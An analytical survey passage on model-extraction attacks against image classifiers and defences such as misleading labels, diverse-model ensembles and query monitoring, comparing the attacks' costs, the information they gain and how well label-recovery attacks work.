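Shafran and colleagues count an attack as worthwhile if it costs less than building the model honestly:

$$n_a\,(p_a+c_a)\;<\;n\,(p+c).$$

Here the provider labels $n$ inputs, paying $p$ for each label and $c$ to collect each input, and $n_a$, $p_a$ and $c_a$ are the same quantities for the attacker. At Amazon's price of 4 cents a label, the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 cost $2,400 to label. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper than that only if each query cost less than 0.012 cents. An attack with 3,000 in-distribution images would break even at 80 cents a query.

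At the 2018 prices that Lee and colleagues gave, $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 target would cost roughly this much:

| Attack | Queries | Cost of queries | Cost of labelling the same pictures by hand | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID pictures, 10% of the training set | 5,000 | $5–50 | $200 | 79% |
| ID pictures, 50% of the training set | 25,000 | $25–250 | $1,000 | 92% |
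| Data-free (DFME) | 20 million | $20,000–200,000 | Not applicable | 87% |

(The accuracy of the data-free surrogate comes from *MISLEADER*, which used different networks.) In the first two rows, labelling with the target costs between a fortieth and a quarter as much as labelling by hand. But the attacker would save at most $975, so the theft is minor. The data-free attack costs at least eight times as much as labelling the whole dataset by hand.

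The argument that an attacker with in-distribution data has little left to steal is weaker when labelling needs expertise. If a specialist charges $5 to grade a scan, labelling 25,000 scans by hand would cost $125,000, while querying the model for those labels would cost at most $250. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data are an exception, although medical inputs are hard to collect, which also protects the provider.

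The worst case for a provider is a task where inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive or impossible to buy. Anyone can gather suspicious computer files, for instance, but an analyst has to establish what each one does. A lender's model is trained on records of which borrowers repaid, and a competitor can invent realistic loan applications but can't buy those records. In both cases, misleading labels would protect very little against an attacker with in-distribution inputs, even though the labels are most of what the provider owns.

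### A defence that doesn't assume strange queries

*MISLEADER* is motivated by this weakness. It argues that large models now learn from broad public data and that attackers may have similar data, so a defence shouldn't depend on attackers sending OOD queries. It aims for a model $d$ that is accurate for customers but hard to imitate, whatever queries the attacker sends.

The paper writes this as a two-level problem, in which the defender chooses $d$ while anticipating how an attacker will respond to it. Let $f_t$ be the original target, $f_s$ the surrogate, and $U$ the agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender solves

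$$\max_d\;\big[U(f_t,d;P)-\lambda\,U(f_s,f_t;Q)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f_s=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),d(x)\big).$$

In the inner problem, the attacker trains the surrogate to match $d$ on queries from $Q$. In the outer problem, the defender chooses $d$ to maximise a score, which is $d$'s agreement with the original target on customers' inputs minus $\lambda$ times the surrogate's agreement with the target on the same inputs. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the two agreements are 0.95 and 0.90, so the score is 0.86. A change that lowered them to 0.94 and 0.50 would raise the score to 0.89, so the defender would accept it.

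The defender doesn't know $Q$, so it simulates the attacker's queries by cropping, flipping and distorting the training pictures, changing their colours and turning some of them grey. A stand-in surrogate takes a few training steps towards $d$ on the altered pictures. Then $d$ takes a step that increases its distance from the stand-in on the altered pictures while keeping it close to the original target and the true labels on unaltered ones. These updates alternate as training continues.

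A customer might also send a flipped or slightly grey photograph of a dog. The training makes $d$ harder to imitate on such pictures, which could make its answers to them less accurate. The paper measures customers' accuracy only on clean test images, where any such loss of accuracy wouldn't appear.

The provider trains three defended models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. The architectures differ because surrogates copied a single defended model best when they shared its architecture. The Ensemble of Diverse Models instead sends each query to only one of its members.

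#### Can it work against ID queries?

If the attacker has ID data, $Q$ equals $P$. Setting the altered pictures aside, the loss that the defender minimises is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x),d(x)\big)\Big].$$

The second loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the surrogate matches $d$. An attacker with a flexible enough network and enough ID queries can bring this divergence close to zero, and the defender then gains almost nothing from that term. Any remaining protection comes from the attacker having too few queries or an unsuitable network.

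The defence's accuracy for customers also helps an attacker who queries with in-distribution data. *MISLEADER* reports that its CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 95.46 per cent of clean test images, compared with 94.91 per cent for the undefended target. An attacker who sent such images and kept only the top class would therefore get slightly better labels than from the undefended model. Hard labels worked as well as true labels for Shafran and colleagues' in-distribution attacker, so there is little reason to expect this attacker to fail.

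The paper's two theorems don't change this. One assumes that $Q$ equals $P$, and shows that the defender's objective has nearly the same value on $n$ training examples as on the whole distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$2B\,\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how flexible the models are. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ at 0.05, the last term is only about $0.005B$. This tells the defender that a measured result is reliable, but the reliable result could still be that the surrogate is excellent.

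The other theorem concerns data-free attacks, in which a generator produces queries from a distribution $P_g$. It bounds the gap between the surrogate's average loss on customers' inputs and its average loss on the generated ones:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2\rho L\,W_1(P,P_g).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, while $\rho$ and $L$ limit how fast the loss and the models can change. An upper bound can't show that the gap is large, though the paper presents this one as support for its defence because a larger distance allows a larger gap. When the attacker's queries are ID, the distance and the gap are both zero. A surrogate that imitates the target well on those queries will then do equally well on the real task, which is what the attacker wants.

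#### Do the tests use ID queries?

The main experiments use two data-free attacks, which query the model with synthetic inputs. Against soft-label DFME on handwritten digits, *MISLEADER* lowered surrogate accuracy from 98.8 to 11.8 per cent, close to random guessing, and ten times as many queries raised it only to 14.1 per cent. The defence was much less effective in the hard-label setting on CIFAR-10, as the earlier comparison of defences showed.

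For attacks with existing images, *MISLEADER* uses Knockoff Nets and says that the queries come from a distribution similar to the target's training data, but it doesn't name the dataset. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained against its defence were about 4 points less accurate than those trained against the Ensemble of Diverse Models combined with MeCo. Since the paper's figures without a defence match those of the 2021 ensemble test, it may also have used that test's pairs of datasets, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 target, which would make the attacker's queries out-of-distribution.

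None of these tests clearly supports the claim that the defence works without OOD queries. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation, the defence doesn't need to detect OOD queries, but that doesn't show that it stops ID ones. A direct test would give the attacker 5,000 or 25,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, as Shafran and colleagues did, and compare the surrogates with and without the defence.

### Queries that no efficient observer can tell apart

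An attacker can hide by sampling ordinary inputs, but then they can't choose the most informative queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, ask whether a learner can choose such queries and still hide. Their learner queries an unknown function while an observer sees every query and answer. It aims to learn the function without the observer learning more than they would from some random examples.

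The formal test of secrecy uses a simulator, a program that gets only random examples of the function and must produce a fake record of queries and answers. If no efficient observer can distinguish the fake record from the real one, the real queries reveal no more than random examples would.

Their simplest construction concerns parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain bits in an input are 1. Suppose the hidden function $f$ depends on the first and last of four bits. The learner wants to know $f(1000)$, which shows whether the first bit counts, but that query would be revealing. The learner already has answers for two random inputs, $f(1011)=0$ and $f(1110)=1$. They add both inputs to the query bit by bit, with $1+1=0$, and send the result, 1101. The answer is 0. Parities add up in the same way as their inputs, so

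$$f(1000)=f(1101)+f(1011)+f(1110)=0+0+1=1,$$

and the learner has the answer without having sent the question.

The full method uses many random inputs, a secret choice of which ones to add, and a few randomly flipped bits. The flipped bits cause some errors, but few enough that the learner can still recover the function. An observer who could distinguish the masked queries from random ones could also solve learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard. Under versions of that assumption, Canetti and Karchmer also give covert algorithms for learning decision trees and for finding the simple parity patterns that best match an arbitrary function.

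A second version deals with an observer who changes the answers. The learner sometimes sends test inputs whose true answers they already know, and stops if a test fails. The observer can't distinguish these tests from the masked queries, so they can't reliably lie about one kind and not the other. The learner needs some correctly labelled examples from the start.

Canetti and Karchmer apply the idea to model stealing, and warn that covert queries would get past any efficient system that monitors queries for signs of extraction. For image classifiers, the result is only a warning in principle, because their algorithms cover parities and decision trees over strings of bits, not neural networks. The masked queries also look like uniformly random strings, and a uniformly random picture is noise, which no customer of a dog-breed classifier would send. A covert attack on that classifier would need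 masked queries that look like photographs of dogs, which their constructions don't provide.

Covert learning is also useful only where random examples aren't enough to learn the function, a condition that *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes as necessary. If they are enough, the observer can learn the function too, and the attacker can learn it from ordinary-looking queries without hiding anything. The same condition limits query monitors. Karchmer (2022) calls a monitor complete if benign clients can use the model freely. A complete monitor has to let through anyone who sends a random sample of ordinary inputs, so it can protect only models that nobody could learn from such a sample. Providers normally train image classifiers on labelled examples of this kind, which shows that a large enough sample is sufficient to learn one.

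## Can the attacker recognise and discard the misleading labels?

An attacker who sees probabilities can sometimes recognise misleading labels, but discarding them leaves only the few true answers to queries the detector missed. Working out what the target would have answered is harder. Against Adaptive Misinformation, attempts to do so have worked well only in tests that gave the attacker unrealistic help. Against the Ensemble of Diverse Models, simple averaging has removed much of the protection on some tasks.

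### Copying the defence, or keeping only confident answers

Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who tries to get round Adaptive Misinformation by treating the defence as part of the model and copying both. They accept that this would work with unlimited queries, since a surrogate that reproduced every answer would also be right about in-distribution inputs. With a limited number of queries, however, the attacker needs the target model's own answers, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) query gets one only if the detector misses it.

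If the detection rate is 90 per cent, collecting 50,000 true answers takes 500,000 queries. At the 2018 prices, that costs $500 to $5,000 instead of $50 to $500. Kariyappa and Qureshi add that the provider could ban a user who sends so many OOD queries. The extra cost is an obstacle but not prohibitive, since some data-free attacks already use 20 million queries.

The attacker could also keep only confident answers. With a threshold of 0.95, every unaltered answer has a top probability above 0.95. In the earlier three-breed example, the misinformation function gave pug a probability of 0.80, so an attacker who knew the threshold could tell that this answer was false. The clue is weaker when the threshold is lower. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested the defence with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.7. At 0.25, an answer of 0.80 could come from either the original model or the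 misinformation function.

Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the attacker would still need many more queries. They add that the provider can hide the difference in confidence by flattening the target model's probabilities, or sharpening the misinformation function's, until both cover the same range. For example, cubing the probabilities 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80 and rescaling them to sum to one raises the highest to 0.99 without changing the top class. They report no experiment to support these points.

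Flattening makes the target's probabilities less informative for everyone, while sharpening means that a customer flagged by mistake gets the wrong breed with 99 per cent confidence. The provider also has to match the confidence of the false answers to that of the true answers the attacker receives. Those true answers are probably for cats that only just passed the threshold, so false answers as confident as the target's answers to dogs could stand out as too confident.

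A hard-label interface removes the confidence clue. The attacker sees "pug" whether its probability was 0.80 or 0.99, and can't see the probabilities of the other classes. In Tang and colleagues' tests on a 200-species bird classifier, surrogates trained under Adaptive Misinformation reached 52.1 per cent accuracy with full probabilities and 27.3 per cent with only the top class. Without the defence, they reached 71.3 and 49.1 per cent.

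*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that no current proactive defence stops attacks on image classifiers that return only labels. It tested an input-perturbation defence and a region-based classifier, and treated changing about 1 per cent of predicted labels as acceptable. Adaptive Misinformation can change most of the labels an attacker receives while changing few of the labels customers receive, so those tests don't establish how well it works.

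### How much a wrong label reveals

Recognising a false label doesn't make it worthless, because it rules out one class. If $K$ classes are equally likely and the attacker learns only that the answer isn't one of them, the information gained is

$$\log_2 K-\log_2(K-1)=\log_2\frac{K}{K-1}\ \text{bits}.$$

With two classes, this is one bit, which is the whole answer. If a spam filter replies "spam" and the attacker knows that the reply is false, the filter's real answer was "not spam". With more classes, a wrong label quickly becomes less useful:

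| Number of classes | Information in a correct label | Information in a label known to be wrong | Wrong labels needed to match one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 22 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.014 bits | 458 |

"Correct" here means the class the target would have named. The calculation assumes that every wrong class is equally likely. If the misinformation function always labelled Pomeranians as pugs and gave no other class that label, an attacker who discovered this rule could recover the full 3.32 bits from a ten-class answer. So 0.15 bits is the least that a label known to be wrong can reveal when the ten classes are equally likely and the attacker knows how the defence chooses labels.

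An attacker who can't recognise the false labels may learn nothing. Suppose a ten-class service gives false labels to 90 per cent of the attacker's queries and spreads them evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each label then has a 10 per cent chance of being the target model's real prediction, the same as a random guess.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Whether a surrogate can learn despite false labels depends on how regular they are. Suppose an attacker sends 100 similar cat pictures to a classifier of ten breeds. The target would label them all Pomeranian, but the defence makes 60 of the labels false:

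- If the false labels are random, the attacker gets 40 Pomeranians and six or seven of each other breed. A surrogate that can hardly tell the cats apart still learns that Pomeranian is the most likely class.
- If the false labels are systematic and all name the pug, the attacker gets 60 pugs and 40 Pomeranians, and the surrogate learns pug.

When random errors are spread evenly across the other classes, the target's class remains the most common label as long as the error rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, or 90 per cent for ten classes. The surrogate needs enough similar examples for the errors to average out. More examples don't help against systematic errors, because the false class remains the most common label.

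Tang and colleagues leave defences that change answers at random each time out of their analysis, because an attacker can repeat the same query and average the noise away if the answers still depend on the true one. Repeating a query doesn't help against Adaptive Misinformation, which isn't random.

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) shows how little a modest amount of random noise may achieve. The attackers had only 100 queries, and the defence flipped 10 per cent of the target's labels at random. On five datasets, surrogates trained on randomly chosen queries reached these accuracies:

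| Dataset | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 70.1% | 62.9% |
| CS | 93.9% | 75.7% | 69.8% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 81.2% | 76.9% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 59.0% | 69.3% |

On four of the datasets, the surrogates were right more often than they agreed with the target. This is probably because the measure of agreement included the flipped labels, which a surrogate can't predict.

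*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on training data, reports that flipping the labels of a strategically chosen subset can have a stronger effect than flipping labels at random. The survey also notes that deep networks don't inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones and tend to fit both. *Model Privacy* (2025) develops a theory of defences that change a model's answers. The theory covers four kinds of learning method, including neural networks, and allows the changes to different answers to depend on one another.

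Adaptive Misinformation should produce mostly systematic errors, because its false labels come from one trained network that is likely to label similar queries alike. Methods for training on noisy labels often rely on the correct labels being the majority or forming the most regular pattern. When the detector flags most of the attacker's queries, the false labels are the majority and form the most regular pattern, so a method that discards labels that don't fit the pattern might discard the true ones.

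Tang and colleagues didn't test a method designed for noisy labels, but they did test a similar attack. It also trains the surrogate to recognise how far each picture has been rotated, which needs no labels from the target. Against Adaptive Misinformation, this extra training made no real difference to surrogate accuracy on the task with 256 kinds of object and lowered it by 1 to 7 points on the other three tasks.

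### Averaging away the ensemble's disagreement

The Ensemble of Diverse Models should be more vulnerable to averaging, because each member answers consistently and the confusion comes only from switching between members. Kariyappa and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to collect answers from only one member, but the attacker can't tell which member answered because the hash function that selects it is secret.

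They also tested an attacker who tries to average all the members' answers. The attacker made five altered copies of each picture by rotating, shifting, stretching and recolouring it at random, and trained the surrogate on the average of the five answers. If the copies reach different members, the average changes smoothly from one picture to the next. Surrogate accuracy was as follows:

| Target's task | No defence | Ensemble | Ensemble with averaging |
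|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothing | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Averaging recovered 83 per cent of the accuracy that the ensemble had removed on CIFAR-100, 62 per cent on flowers and 53 per cent on digits. (The flower result is identical to the paper's figure for an ensemble of five ordinary models, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.)

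Kariyappa and colleagues give two reasons why the attack still works less well than copying an undefended model. The perceptual hash sends most altered copies to the same member, so the average often leaves some members out. If each copy had a 70 per cent chance of reaching the usual member, all five copies would reach it for about one picture in six. Stronger alterations would reach more members, but they also change what the picture shows, which changes each member's answer.

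Averaging may have made the CIFAR-10 surrogate worse because altering the pictures lowered accuracy by more than averaging raised it. When Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN, they tried a similar attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 target. Averaging over randomly distorted copies lowered surrogate accuracy from 87.4 to 65.4 per cent. Tang and colleagues only cropped and flipped the pictures, and the surrogate of their undefended target stayed at about 87 per cent. However, the harm from distortion doesn't explain why the CIFAR-100 surrogate improved by ten points.

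The attack needs five times as many queries, so an attacker with 50,000 pictures sends 250,000, which would cost $250 to $2,500 at the 2018 prices. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that sending many altered copies could also expose the attacker to an account-level detector such as PRADA. They consider the attack costly, but this expense is a small obstacle if the copied model is valuable.

Averaging the answers to altered copies of an image should do little to remove Adaptive Misinformation's false labels. If the detector flags a photo of a cat, it will probably flag a slightly cropped version too, and the misinformation function will probably give a similar false answer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, averaging over altered copies raised the surrogate's accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, and lowered it by 2 to 3 points on the other two tasks.

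### Reconstructing the original answers

A more ambitious attacker tries to reverse the defence. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, proposed an attack that first identifies the provider's defence and then trains a network to restore the original probabilities. To get training examples, the attacker applies the same kind of defence to their own small models and compares the answers before and after.

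Tang and colleagues tested this attack, leaving out the first step because they assumed that the attacker already knew the defence. They used 20 small models to make a million pairs of original and altered answers. They also devised a stronger method, the partial Bayes attack. If $\hat Y$ is the answer received and $Y$ the original, the best guess by squared error is

$$\tilde Y=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat Y],$$

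the average of all original answers that could have led to the one received. The attacker approximates it with a large lookup table of original and altered answers.

The table shows surrogate accuracy in their tests with 50,000 natural pictures. The last three columns are for targets protected by Adaptive Misinformation:

| Target's task | No defence | No recovery | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
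| 256 kinds of object | 83.0% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| 200 bird species | 71.3% | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 87.1% |

The partial Bayes attack removed almost all the protection. It also worked when the attacker used Jacobian-based augmentation, raising the score of the object classifier's surrogate from 37.8 to 62.9 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent without a defence. D-DAE improved the surrogate only slightly on one task and made it worse on the other three.

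In the QUEEN paper, Chen and colleagues report nearly the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Under Adaptive Misinformation, surrogate accuracy was 83.2 per cent without recovery, 78.4 per cent with D-DAE and 86.9 per cent with partial Bayes. This is weak confirmation, because they took their version of partial Bayes from Tang and colleagues.

#### How realistic is the lookup table?

The partial Bayes result depends on information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Tang and colleagues filled the lookup table with samples drawn around the target's original answers to the attacker's queries, and the defence hides those answers. They say that they kept the samples from being too close to the original answers and that the attacker doesn't know which samples belong to which query.

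The samples were still close to the original probabilities. With the paper's settings, an original probability of 0.90 would typically vary by about 0.03 for a ten-class target and by less than 0.01 for the bird classifier. The false answer may also show which samples to use, because the misinformation function responds to the picture and its answer could be almost unique to that picture. If the table paired each sample with the false answer for the same picture, looking up the false answer would return samples of that picture's original probabilities. The paper doesn't explain how it built these pairs for Adaptive Misinformation.

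Tang and colleagues also assume the attacker can apply the same alteration as the provider. For Adaptive Misinformation, the attacker would need a copy of the misinformation function, which the provider keeps on its server. Their results therefore show what an exceptionally well-informed attacker might recover. When they trained D-DAE's network on the lookup table instead of pairs from the small models, the bird surrogate improved from 39.1 to 53.4 per cent, so the source of the pairs matters.

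#### A limit on recovery

No method can restore information that the altered answers don't contain. Suppose a defence returns the class probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) whether the original was (0.9, 0.1, 0) or (0.1, 0.9, 0). If both originals are equally likely, the attacker's best guess is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which doesn't identify the top class.

Tang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the error of any recovery method. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes,

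$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde Y-Y\rVert^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)\Big),$$

where the conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the originals remain once the attacker has seen the altered answers. The more uncertainty remains, the larger the unavoidable error. (Because each answer's probabilities sum to one, the formula needs $C-1$ in place of $C$ to give a useful bound.)

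*Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes defended answers as the original plus a perturbation and includes Adaptive Misinformation among such defences. That description better fits defences that distort every answer, since Adaptive Misinformation replaces most flagged answers almost entirely with a second model's answers. An attacker can then recover the original only by exploiting a relationship between the two models' answers, such as the second model tending to answer "pug" when the first would answer "Pomeranian".

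Recovery is much easier when a defence leaves the top class unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' tests, QUEEN reduced the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.0 per cent, the same as random guessing, when the attacker trained on the returned probabilities. An attacker who kept only the top class reached 81.2 per cent, and one who used partial Bayes reached 84.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues accept that QUEEN's protection is limited when an attacker can restore the top class, but note that training all the models needed for recovery takes considerable resources.

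### Mislead or refuse?

A provider could refuse to answer flagged queries, or give every class the same probability. With either response, the attacker can see which queries to discard and which kinds of picture get useful answers, and then send more of those pictures.

The earlier calculation gives a rough measure of how much the deception helps. The table shows the average information that a ten-class target reveals per OOD query, assuming equally likely classes and evenly spread false labels. An undefended target reveals 3.32 bits.

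| Reply to flagged queries | 90% detection rate | 50% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| False label that the attacker can't recognise | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Refusal or uniform answer | 0.33 bits | 1.66 bits |
| False label that the attacker can recognise | 0.47 bits | 1.74 bits |

Misleading labels protect better than refusals only if the attacker can't recognise them. An attacker who recognises a false label learns that the query was flagged, as with a refusal, and can also rule out a class. A provider might therefore do better to refuse flagged queries if the confidence scores it returns reveal which labels are false.

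Refusing is also more honest towards customers whom the detector flags by mistake. Someone who submits a blurred photo of their dog learns that the service couldn't identify the breed and can take another picture. A uniform answer is less clear, because software that displays only the top class may show an arbitrary breed. A hard-label service can't return a uniform answer, so it has to refuse or name a class.

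Shafran and colleagues' modified CIFAR-10 target, which flagged 4.7 per cent of ordinary pictures, gives an idea of the numbers. For 10,000 customer queries, the choices compare roughly as follows:

| Reply to flagged queries | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own answer | 9,550 | 450 | 0 |
| A false answer | 9,320 | 680 | 0 |
| A refusal | 9,320 | 210 | 470 |

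The last row assumes that every false answer was wrong. Refusing gives customers fewer wrong answers than having no defence, because the target would have mislabelled many of the flagged pictures. Atli and colleagues suggest that a provider needs accurate detection before it uses false predictions to watermark a surrogate, and the same condition applies to misleading labels.
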